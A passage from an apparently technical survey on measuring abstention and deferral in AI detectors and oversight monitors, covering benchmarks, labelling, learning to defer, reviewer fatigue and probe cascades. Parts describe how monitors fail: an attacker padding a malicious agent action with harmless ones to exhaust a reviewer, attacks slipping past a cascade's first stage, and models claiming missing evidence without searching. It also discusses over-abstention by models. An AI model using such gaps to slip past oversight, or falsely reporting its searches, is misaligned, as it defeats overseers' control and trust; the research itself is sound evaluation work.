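A test can credit justified abstentions only if it includes cases that the evidence leaves undetermined. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that reads many documents about a case, picks the reason for its outcome, and gives no answer when the weighted support for every reason is too low. The evaluation started from 1,000 labelled cases, but a filter removed every case labelled "not determinable", among others, and only 33 remained for testing. Wu therefore makes no quantitative claim about the benefit of abstaining. When a test set has no undetermined cases, every abstention is an over-abstention, so abstaining can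 only lower a system's score.

### Benchmarks that include unanswerable cases

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind for general questions. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Among the 20 language models tested, larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. A carefully written system prompt helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues argue that it did not fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

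Newer models still have trouble when they must find the evidence themselves. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about real, de-identified hospital records. The systems searched each patient's record with a set of tools and answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate":

- "Lack of data" means that the record doesn't contain the evidence the question requires.
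- "Medically ambiguous" means that the evidence is there but doesn't support a single defensible reading.

One question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan, as judged by blood creatinine. If the record has only one creatinine result from that period, and it is normal, the answer is "lack of data", because a later rise could have gone unmeasured. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the usual thresholds don't apply and the answer is "medically ambiguous". More records might resolve the first case, but the second needs an expert.

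Over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. All the published rates fit a split of 150 undetermined and 600 settled cases, so the counts can be recovered. In the last two columns below, every run is assumed to have returned a verdict, and either kind of "indeterminate" counts as correct on an undetermined case.

| System | Accuracy | Over-commitments (of 150) | Over-abstentions (of 600) | Total abstentions | Abstention precision |
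|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 58 | 46 | 138 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 48 | 63 | 165 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 32 | 67 | 185 | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 59 | 99 | 190 | 48% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 83 | 63 | 130 | 52% |

By the recovered counts, seven of the 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues evaluated abstained more often than the reference labels called for. The paper concludes that all 16 abstain too little because each had a higher over-commitment rate than over-abstention rate, but the two rates have different denominators. GPT-5.6 Luna abstained on about 190 cases when 150 were undetermined, and about half of its abstentions were on cases that the record settled. Telling it to abstain more would not fix its main problem, which is abstaining on the wrong cases.

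Precision was even lower when a system had to pick the right kind of "indeterminate". Across the 16 systems, it ranged from 46% to 67% for "lack of data" and from 26% to 65% for "medically ambiguous".

### Who decides that the evidence is insufficient

All these rates depend on the "undetermined" label, which is harder to establish than "harmful" or "benign". As with the bullets in the firearms studies, learning the truth later doesn't show whether the evidence was enough to determine it.

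#### Annotators and written criteria

The usual method is to ask people or use models in their place. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, clinicians reviewed written criteria for each type of question, such as the rule about a single creatinine result. Three AI systems then applied the criteria to every case, and the majority answer became the label. The systems were unanimous on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. The other 11 cases, where all three gave different answers, went to clinicians.

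Clinicians also checked a sample, and the label matched the clinician's answer in 64 of 70 cases, including all 46 where the models had been unanimous. In the 25 cases that two clinicians reviewed, they agreed only 80% of the time. The clinicians worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could easily miss a test result that all three models had overlooked. Two of the three labelling models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 systems tested, which may have helped their scores.

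Disagreement between annotators doesn't by itself show that the evidence is insufficient, because they also disagree when someone was careless or misread the rules. When clinicians marked errors in the models' reports, they found misapplied criteria more often than missing evidence or any other error. Agreement can also mislead, since annotators may share a standard that is too strict or too lax.

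An "undetermined" label also holds only for a particular body of evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested an automated fact-checker on 65 claims about Wikipedia topics that annotators had labelled "not enough information". Given a small store of selected passages, the system matched that label on 49 claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it matched on 14, and 48 of the 51 mismatches were definite verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the system had over-committed or had found evidence that the annotators missed.

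#### Removing the evidence on purpose

An evaluator can avoid some of these disputes by removing evidence that is known to matter. The same group did this with 300 real-world claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). For each claim, they prepared two packets of equal size. One mixed the evidence that human annotators had used with passages written for other claims. The other contained only passages written for other claims, so a system that gave a verdict did so without the annotators' evidence.

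They tested one model as a single judge at two sizes, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. They also tested a "Tribunal", in which some model calls propose quotations from the packet, a program checks that the quotations exist, and a model call acting as auditor decides what each one shows. The table's last column, calculated from the published counts, covers the 255 claims whose reference label was a verdict.

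| System | Verdicts without the evidence (of 300) | Share of those that matched the reference label | Abstentions with the evidence (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 (14%) | 63% | 60 (24%) |
| 27B judge | 21 (7%) | 81% | 113 (44%) |
| Tribunal, 9B throughout | 38 (13%) | 74% | 98 (38%) |
| Tribunal, 27B auditor | 25 (8%) | 76% | 113 (44%) |

The larger judge over-committed half as often as the smaller one, but it over-abstained almost twice as often. If the test had included only the packets without evidence, the larger judge would have looked much better at recognising when evidence was missing. In the full results, it mostly looks more reluctant to decide. An evidence-removal test therefore needs to include every case both with and without the evidence.

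The main objection is that a verdict without the annotators' evidence may still be well founded. The model may know the answer from its training, or a passage written for another claim may also bear on this one. Supported and refuted claims each made up 35% of the sample, so always giving the same verdict would have been right 35% of the time. The systems matched the label on 63% to 81% of the claims they decided, which suggests that they were using some real information, so Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat these verdicts as clear errors. An evaluator who wants verdicts based on the record alone should say so in the instructions and then count verdicts that rely on outside knowledge as over-commitment.

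Some of the verdicts clearly had no basis. For example, the all-9B Tribunal returned "refuted" for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It quoted a passage about an unrelated news story that mentioned a prank website called React 365, and its auditor accepted the passage as evidence about the claim's source. The quotation was real, so it passed the program that checked quotations.

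Artificial gaps may also differ from natural ones. An attacker chooses which logs to delete and may leave a record that looks complete. A detector that handles randomly removed passages well could still miss these deletions.

#### Proving that no verdict is possible

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) removes the need for annotators by constructing cases in pairs. Each pair describes an update to an AI agent, such as a new rule about who may access a service. The update turns out to be safe in one case and harmful in the other, but the record available before deployment is identical in both, so no verifier that sees only this record can tell them apart.

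Suppose the verifier approves the update with probability p, blocks it with probability q and abstains with probability r. These probabilities are the same in both situations because the record is the same. Approving is the error in the harmful situation, so the error rate there is p, and blocking is the error in the safe one, so the error rate there is q. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two error rates is at least

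(1 − r)/2

A verifier that abstains 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two situations. Behera and Payal built 272 pairs with 50 rounds of updates each and confirmed that all 13,600 records matched byte for byte. As expected, nine decision rules each gave the same answer for both members of every pair.

The proof shows that the record doesn't settle the case, but guessing could still be reasonable, because the bound applies to the worse of the two situations. If 99% of such records belonged to safe updates, approving all of them would be wrong only 1% of the time on average, as with the deleted scripts. The pairs are also artificial, and Behera and Payal don't estimate how often real audits face the same problem. Outside a constructed benchmark, an evaluator can rarely prove that the available evidence fits both answers.

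Their own monitor goes beyond that record. Once the update is final, it collects new harm outcomes for each group of users and uses them to decide whether the update should be deployed. It has four outputs: deploy, hold, "cannot determine" and "unsupported". It computes a range of plausible harm rates for each group and returns "cannot determine" if the range for a required group crosses the safety limit and no group is clearly above it. For group g after n outcomes, the range extends on each side of the observed rate by

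√( log(2/α_n) / 2n ), where α_n = α / (G · n · (n + 1))

Here G is the number of groups and α is the accepted chance of error. With two groups, an α of 5% and an observed harm rate of 10% in both, the range extends 9.5 points each way after 1,000 outcomes per group. Its upper end is 19.5%, above the 15% safety limit, so the monitor can't determine whether the update is safe. After 10,000 outcomes per group, the range extends 3.4 points each way and its upper end is 13.4%, below the limit, so the monitor approves the update.

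The monitor returns "unsupported" when the way outcomes were collected breaks its assumptions, for instance if harmed users are less likely to be counted. Collecting more data the same way would narrow the range around a wrong number. Because the two outputs are separate, the operator can tell whether to wait for more outcomes or change how they are collected. The monitor can't detect hidden bias in its own data, so it can return "unsupported" only if someone has declared the problem.

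### Logging the cause of each abstention

Even with perfect labels, an over-abstention rate doesn't identify which part of a detector needs repair, because a detector is often a chain of components and several of them can produce the same "no verdict".

In the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, a language model reads up to eight passages and gives a verdict and an assessment of each passage. A program then applies validation rules and replaces any verdict that fails one with "not enough information". On 293 claims with small stores of selected evidence, the system abstained on 34 of the 215 that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, an over-abstention rate of 16%.

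In 33 of those 34 cases, the judge had received all the annotators' evidence. It abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a verdict that the rules overturned, and 10 of those verdicts were right. To someone who saw only the final results, the judge would have looked too cautious in all 33 cases.

The most damaging rule was meant for claims about what someone had said. Words such as "declared" or "states" triggered a second review of whether the passages established who said what, so the rule also fired on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states". The second review withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. On the AVeriTeC dataset of real-world claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. They made almost no difference on the two Wikipedia datasets.

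Five of the 18 overturned verdicts had a different problem. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule caught the contradiction but could only abstain. Using the judge's own assessments of the passages would have given the right verdict in all five.

Repairing the rules would not fix the judge's 15 abstentions, which may not need fixing. When a passage described a film as science fiction, the judge did not take this as proof that the film wasn't horror, and it did not reject a claim merely because it came from a satirical website. The annotators accepted both inferences. Pavlíček and colleagues, who had an AI model propose the categories, interpret these cases as the judge applying a stricter standard of proof. If the abstentions do need fixing, clearer instructions about which inferences to accept might help.

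The proportions also change with the model. When ten different judges read the same packets under an earlier set of rules, they abstained 476 times on claims with a definite label. The judges caused 391 of these abstentions and the rules caused 85. For one model, the rules caused 3 of 82 abstentions, and for another they caused 10 of 17. The researchers had not checked whether those packets contained enough evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been warranted.

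A useful log entry for an abstention would therefore include:

- the verdict and score before any threshold or rule changed them;
- the component that caused the abstention, and which rule if there were several;
- the reason the detector gave, including any evidence it called missing;
- the sources it searched and what each search returned.

The fact-checking study also counted timeouts and malformed replies as errors, not as abstentions. None of this logging requires new labels. Pavlíček and colleagues based their analysis entirely on existing annotations and on replies and passages the system had already saved.

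### Whether a stated reason should earn credit

A language model can easily report that a log is missing without looking for it. If a detector gets extra credit for explaining its abstentions this way, training will reinforce the explanation even when the model hasn't looked for the log.

One case in *CliniCARE-Bench* comes close to this. A patient with liver disease was admitted with confusion and fluid in the abdomen. The record contains no test of the fluid, so it is impossible to tell whether it was infected, and the right answer is "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one credited with raising the missing test as a problem, but it still answered no. The three systems that gave the right answer met none of the criteria for a proper investigation, which included confirming whether the test had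 been done.

The benchmark's stricter score would not catch those three. Its "defect-free accuracy" counts a right answer only if the system took no prohibited shortcut, such as ruling out an infection without a test result. A system that abstains without investigating takes no shortcut, so its answer still counts. The score also has to require certain searches to distinguish abstentions based on evidence from those made without looking for any.

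Chatrath and colleagues already record the data that such a requirement needs. Each type of question has a list of record sources that the system should consult, and a search counts even if it finds nothing, since an empty result may be the proof that the evidence is missing. On average, 15 of the 16 systems consulted between 81% and 90% of the required sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro consulted only 69%, yet it did best on undetermined cases, with the lowest over-commitment rate. These averages cover all cases, so they don't show whether its correct abstentions were the ones with poor searches. An evaluator could find out by giving credit for "lack of data" only when the log shows a search in the right place, but the published scores don't link abstentions to searches.

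#### Supplying the missing evidence

A stronger check is to supply the missing evidence, since a detector that abstained for lack of it should then reach a verdict. The paired packets in the evidence-removal study allow a rough version of this check. Without the annotators' evidence, the 9B judge abstained on 257 of the 300 claims. With the evidence, it gave a verdict on between 160 and 170 of those 257. The 27B judge abstained on 279 claims without the evidence and gave a verdict on between 125 and 129 of those with it. These are ranges because the published totals don't determine the exact counts. Some of the remaining abstentions were correct, because annotators had labelled 45 of the 300 claims "not enough information" even with all the evidence.

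Models also change their verdicts for no good reason, so an evaluator needs a baseline for how often this happens. When Pavlíček and colleagues resent 293 unchanged requests to their judge, it changed its verdict on 20. An evaluator should therefore repeat some cases unchanged and, in others, add an irrelevant document of the same length as the real evidence. If the irrelevant document changes as many verdicts as the real evidence does, the stated reason for abstaining was not the real one.

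When Behera and Payal supplied their monitor with up to 20,000 outcomes per update in simulation, it met their criterion for a correct decision on both members of all 272 pairs. In a separate test with 18 combinations of harm rate, group size and missing data, it became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four. Evidence that would settle a case in principle may therefore take too long to collect.

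The most direct version would supply only the item that the detector named. None of these studies did that, but one version of the fact-checker came close. A model could name a missing fact before giving a verdict, and the system then searched for it. In the full Wikipedia collection, the initial search had failed to return complete evidence for 19 claims for which complete evidence existed. The extra searches completed the evidence for only one of them. The model may have named the wrong fact, or the search may have failed to find the right one. Supplying the named fact directly would help distinguish between these explanations.

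When a detector abstains because a case is "medically ambiguous", adding more of the patient's routine records should not change its answer, and qualified reviewers who see everything should still disagree or decline to decide. If the detector gives a confident verdict after seeing one more lab result, its stated reason was wrong, even if it was right to abstain.

A search can't always be required before abstaining, because some monitors have only a second to act or no access to the relevant files. Such a monitor can truthfully report that it did not search. The operator should record this as a separate cause of abstention and not count the abstention as warranted until someone has checked whether the evidence existed.

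## Measuring the whole system when cases are deferred

Someone or something still has to decide every case on which the system abstains. The calculations so far mostly assumed that the system blocked the case, let it through, or passed it to a reviewer who was always right. Real reviewers make mistakes and have limited time, so the score should include their results too.

### Counting the reviewer's errors

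System-level loss covers every case, whoever decides it. It has three parts: the cost of the detector's errors on the cases it keeps, the cost of the reviewer's errors on the deferred cases, and the cost of the reviews. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it as an average over cases:

L = average of [ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) if the detector keeps case x, or ℓ_exp(x, y, m) if it defers ]

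Here y is the true class, h(x) is the detector's verdict and m is the reviewer's. The first cost, ℓ, depends on whether the detector is right. The second, ℓ_exp, depends on whether the reviewer is right and can include a fee for the review.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example misses 30% of the deferred harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of the deferred benign ones. With the earlier costs (100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm, 2 for a review), the results are:

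| | Kept by the detector | Deferred to the reviewer | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases stopped | 70 | 14 | 84 of 100 |
| Harmful cases let through | 10 | 6 | 16 of 100 |
| Benign cases blocked | 27 | 9 | 36 of 900 |
| Cost of misses | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Cost of false alarms | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Cost of reviews | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| Total cost | 1,270 | 910 | 2,180 |

The system now detects 84% of the harm with a false-positive rate of 4%. Its total cost was 1,490 with a perfect reviewer and is now 2,180, slightly more than the 2,170 for flagging every uncertain case without a review. The two costs are equal when the reviewer's miss rate is 29.5%. Many reviewers may miss more than that. The paid testers described in the first section let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

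The two policies have almost the same total penalty but make different errors. Compared with flagging all the uncertain cases, using the reviewer lets six more harmful cases through and blocks 81 fewer benign ones. If the penalty for a miss were 50 instead of 100, the reviewer would be clearly worthwhile, with a total of 1,380 against 1,670 for flagging.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a model using the reviewer's performance on each case instead of a fixed penalty for abstaining. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that often fails to recognise melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

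Madras and colleagues prove that a fixed price is the special case of a reviewer with constant loss. Suppose the reviewer's expected loss is α on every case, and each deferral also carries a fee of γ. Every deferral then costs α + γ, whatever the case, so training with this reviewer is the same as training with an abstention price of

c = α + γ

A reviewer who is always right has an α of 0, which leaves only the fee. The earlier rule for choosing among three answers assumed such a reviewer.

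The reviewer in the running example does not have a constant loss. A deferred harmful case has an expected review loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and a deferred benign case has one of 0.1 × 10 = 1. If a case has probability p of being harmful, deferring it therefore costs

2 + 30p + 1 · (1 − p) = 3 + 29p

Clearing the case has an expected loss of 100p, which is lower than the loss from deferring when p is below 3/71, or 4.2%. Flagging it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), which is lower than the loss from deferring when p is above 7/39, or 17.9%. The detector should therefore defer only when p is between 4.2% and 17.9%. This range is narrower than the 2% to 80% that would be right with a perfect reviewer, because this reviewer releases too many of the cases that are probably harmful.

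On average, 18.2% of the deferred cases are harmful, which is just above the upper limit, so flagging them all costs slightly less than reviewing them all. If the detector's scores separate the more suspicious cases from the rest, flagging those and deferring the others would cost less than either policy. The earlier advice to send the 97 flagged cases to the reviewer as well no longer holds, because doing so would cost 2,321 and the false alarms it is meant to prevent cost only 270.

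Mozannar and Sontag show that when all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer if the reviewer is at least as likely as the detector to be right about the case. A single confidence cutoff can't implement this rule if the reviewer's accuracy varies from case to case.

Training the detector and the deferral rule together can make the combined system more accurate. Suppose a reviewer judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the detector can only draw a straight line between classes. A detector trained alone tries to fit both groups and may fit neither. If training takes the reviewer into account, the detector can concentrate on the smaller group and defer the larger one. Its accuracy over all cases may be poor, but the combined system is more accurate than it would be with the detector trained alone.

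The main practical difficulty is getting data on the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs examples of the reviewer's decisions, and Madras and colleagues tested theirs with simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. A detector fitted to one reviewer's weaknesses may also work poorly with another reviewer. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

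### A perfect reviewer with limited time

Reviewers often have time for only some of the cases. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, study this limit in the moderation of online comments. Their system ranks comments by a review score and sends a fixed share α, taken from the top, to a simulated moderator who is always right. A classifier decides the rest. The accuracy of the combination, which they call oracle-model collaborative accuracy, is

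OC-Acc(α) = Acc + α · RE(α)

Acc is the classifier's accuracy if it decides every case. RE, the review efficiency, is the share of reviewed cases that the classifier would have got wrong. The example detector defers 11% of cases. If it would clear those cases when it couldn't defer, Acc is 94.3%, RE is 20/110, or 18.2%, and the combined accuracy is 96.3%.

Oracle-model collaborative AUC applies the same idea at every threshold. The threshold affects only the cases that the classifier decides, and the moderator's verdicts remain correct. This is equivalent to moving every reviewed harmful case to the top of the ranking and every reviewed benign case to the bottom, then calculating AUC. For the example detector's three labels, the collaborative AUC is 0.943, compared with 0.917 when the abstentions are ranked in the middle.

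Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which comments to review, with between 0.1% and 20% of comments reviewed. Reviewing the comments whose predicted probability of being toxic was closest to 50% gave a higher collaborative AUC than reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores. On Wikipedia comments, the way of choosing comments mattered more than the classifier used.

If the reviewer is assumed to be perfect, collaborative AUC can be high even when the detector contributes little. A detector that both scores cases and picks them for review at random has an AUC of 0.5 without review, but its collaborative AUC is 0.60 when 11% of cases are reviewed and 1 when all of them are. Collaborative AUCs are therefore comparable only at the same review share, and they should be reported with the AUC without review.

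It also hides the damage reviewers do. Compared with clearing all the uncertain cases, the fallible reviewer in the running example catches 14 harmful cases but blocks nine benign ones, so accuracy rises only from 94.3% to 94.8%. The collaborative AUC calculated with this reviewer's actual verdicts is 0.877, below the 0.917 for the detector's labels alone.

Pavlíček and colleagues let their fact-checking Tribunal replace a judge's verdict, and counted the errors it corrected separately from the errors it introduced. For the smaller judge, the number of correct verdicts rose from 186 to 195 out of 300. They report that the replacements overturned 4% to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, so the net gain of nine came from about 17 corrected errors and eight new ones.

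Assuming a perfect reviewer may make the wrong review strategy look best. People probably often disagree about the comments with the most uncertain classifier scores, so a real moderator would be least reliable on them. Kivlichan and colleagues call the perfect reviewer a simplifying assumption and leave tests with real moderators to later work.

### A reviewer who gets tired

A cap on reviews assumes that the reviewer works equally well up to the limit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines as the number of reviews grows. A guard scores actions proposed by a coding agent, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to the reviewer. The test set contains 125 actions chosen to be difficult, including disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming.

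The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action on review number n is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Turan varied the share of actions sent to review:

| Capacity | Best share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is reviewed |
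|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending about two thirds of them. But that result follows from the assumed formula, and no people took part. Turan also measured how often three language-model personas, acting as reviewers, agreed about which actions are risky. The reference labels are Turan's own judgments. Turan acknowledges these limits and calls for a study with human reviewers.

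The formula is still useful for showing how the cost of a review can depend on the length of the queue. If harmful cases are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who takes all 110 deferred cases in the running example would miss 29.5% of the harmful ones on average, almost exactly the miss rate assumed earlier. Two such reviewers with 55 cases each would miss about 0.5%. If they still wrongly flagged 10% of the benign cases, the total cost would fall from about 2,180 to 1,590, with the same number of reviews at the same fee.

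An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, one guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one is about the 45th review, 20 past capacity, so it has a 40% chance of getting through. A guard that sends only 26% of routine actions keeps the reviewer within capacity for about 100 harmless actions, but this protects the system only if the guard sends the malicious action to the reviewer.

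### Measured results from systems that defer

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measured the second decision instead of assuming its outcome. The paper tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question written by the developer. Jev scored 970 prompts for a small language model, 720 labelled harmful and 250 benign. The system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and answered those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release.

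The middle band led to 79 reviews, in which Jev blocked 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts and 6 of the 43 answers to benign ones. This reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 and raised the number of benign prompts refused from 4 to 10. Blocking 19% of the 79 answers at random would have stopped about as many answers to harmful prompts and about eight answers to benign ones, so the reviews were only slightly better than chance.

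One likely reason is that the reviewer wasn't independent. Jev was checking cases it had already found difficult, and it was given only the answer, without the question. An answer can look harmless until you know what the user asked. The test may also understate the value of the reviews, because it counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered language model, and six were safe.

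A simpler system that blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more answered only 17 harmful prompts but refused 27 benign ones. Neither system was better on both measures. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both to refuse the same number of benign prompts, the system with reviews did slightly better, but its advantage was not consistent on held-out data.

#### How much review a target requires

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from the reliability an organisation needs and look for the cheapest oversight policy that achieves it. They choose the policy on one set of cases and test it on another. On the 750 hospital-record questions in *CliniCARE-Bench*, GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 alone on 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability requirement, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would therefore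 require 96 more reviews per thousand cases, despite its slightly higher accuracy.

A perfect reviewer could meet the target with smaller shares than these. If such a reviewer took a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases, accuracy would rise to about 83%. Part of the gap probably arises because a policy qualifies only if the held-out results support the target with enough confidence. The required share also depends on the model of human oversight, which the evaluator specifies when using READY, so an operator with better or worse reviewers would need to recalculate it.

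#### Cascades from a probe to a larger model

The second decision-maker can also be a larger model, as in a cascade, where a detector that needs little compute screens every case and passes some to the larger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, so running it takes very little extra compute. A separately prompted language model classifies the requests that score between the probe's two thresholds.

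When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. This error rate combined both kinds of error and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. In another comparison, the cascade had a lower loss than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini, but these results come from test datasets. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

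A cascade can beat its larger model because the two models make different mistakes. The second model only needs to be better than the first on the cases it receives. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), passing a probe's most uncertain cases to a language model improved the results even when the language model was less accurate than the probe overall.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic cascade whose first stage can clear an exchange or pass it to a second stage, but can never refuse it. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without blocking users. But the second stage never receives what the first one clears, so it can't catch harm that the first one misses. If the first stage passed on 95% of attacks and the second caught 90% of those, the cascade would detect only 85.5% of all attacks.

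In an early version of the cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total compute because it processed all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe, and adding a probe to the second stage, cut the system's compute to an eighth. In a trial on production traffic, the new cascade flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. A lower flag rate means fewer interruptions, but it doesn't show how much harm the cascade catches. The evidence for that comes from more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, in which nobody found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

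### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Some monitors supervise a machine that is already acting, such as a car or a drone. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for them. Let S be the average safety of the system and M the average amount of its task that it completes:

- Safety gain is S with the monitor minus S without it.
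- Residual hazard is S with perfect perception minus S with the monitor.
- Availability cost is M without the monitor minus M with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. If all errors are equally dangerous and all needless alarms equally disruptive, the three measures are rescaled versions of the detection rate, the miss rate and the false-positive rate. They are more informative when the evaluator measures what happens to the machine.

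Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian while faults such as smoke or sun glare disturbed its camera. The monitor stopped the car when an image had too little contrast or an object appeared implausibly. It did well when measured by errors in individual images, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When measured by accidents and driving time, the same three figures were 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800. The monitor prevented half of the accidents, which occurred in about eight of the 53 runs without it, but it also removed 80% of the driving time because a single alarm ended the run.

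The measures can be adapted to the running example by counting harmful cases that get through as hazard and blocked benign cases as lost service, both per case read:

| Policy | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Let the uncertain cases through | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 3,270 |
| Send them to the fallible reviewer | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 2,180 |
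| Block them | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.117 | 2,170 |
| Block all 1,000 cases | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 | 9,000 |

A monitor that blocks everything has the best possible safety gain and residual hazard, but it also blocks every benign request, which availability cost measures directly. This measure should also include delays, because a benign request that waits a day for approval loses some of its value even if the reviewer releases it.

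The problem shows up in system-level loss only if false alarms carry a realistic penalty. With a penalty of 100 for a miss, blocking everything produces about four times as much loss as using the reviewer. If the penalty for a miss were above about 526, blocking everything would produce less loss. That result could be correct for an extremely dangerous service, or it could mean that someone has underestimated the value of the benign cases.

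Collaborative accuracy also exposes such a monitor when most cases are benign, because the monitor misclassifies nearly all the unreviewed cases. Collaborative AUC doesn't expose it because, like ordinary AUC, it does not depend on the threshold in use.

A system can also have a good ratio of benefit to cost while leaving most of its work undone. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) compare a system that completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request with one that completes 90% at $0.10. If each completed request is worth $1, the first has the better ratio, 20 against 9. Subtracting cost from benefit puts the second system ahead, with $0.80 per request against $0.19. They apply this comparison only to systems that stay within fixed limits on severe harms, so a system can't make up for such harms by completing more work.

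Stopping isn't always safe either. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects every landing site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly over a road. A needless rejection can therefore cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent, and the safety gain was negative on some images.
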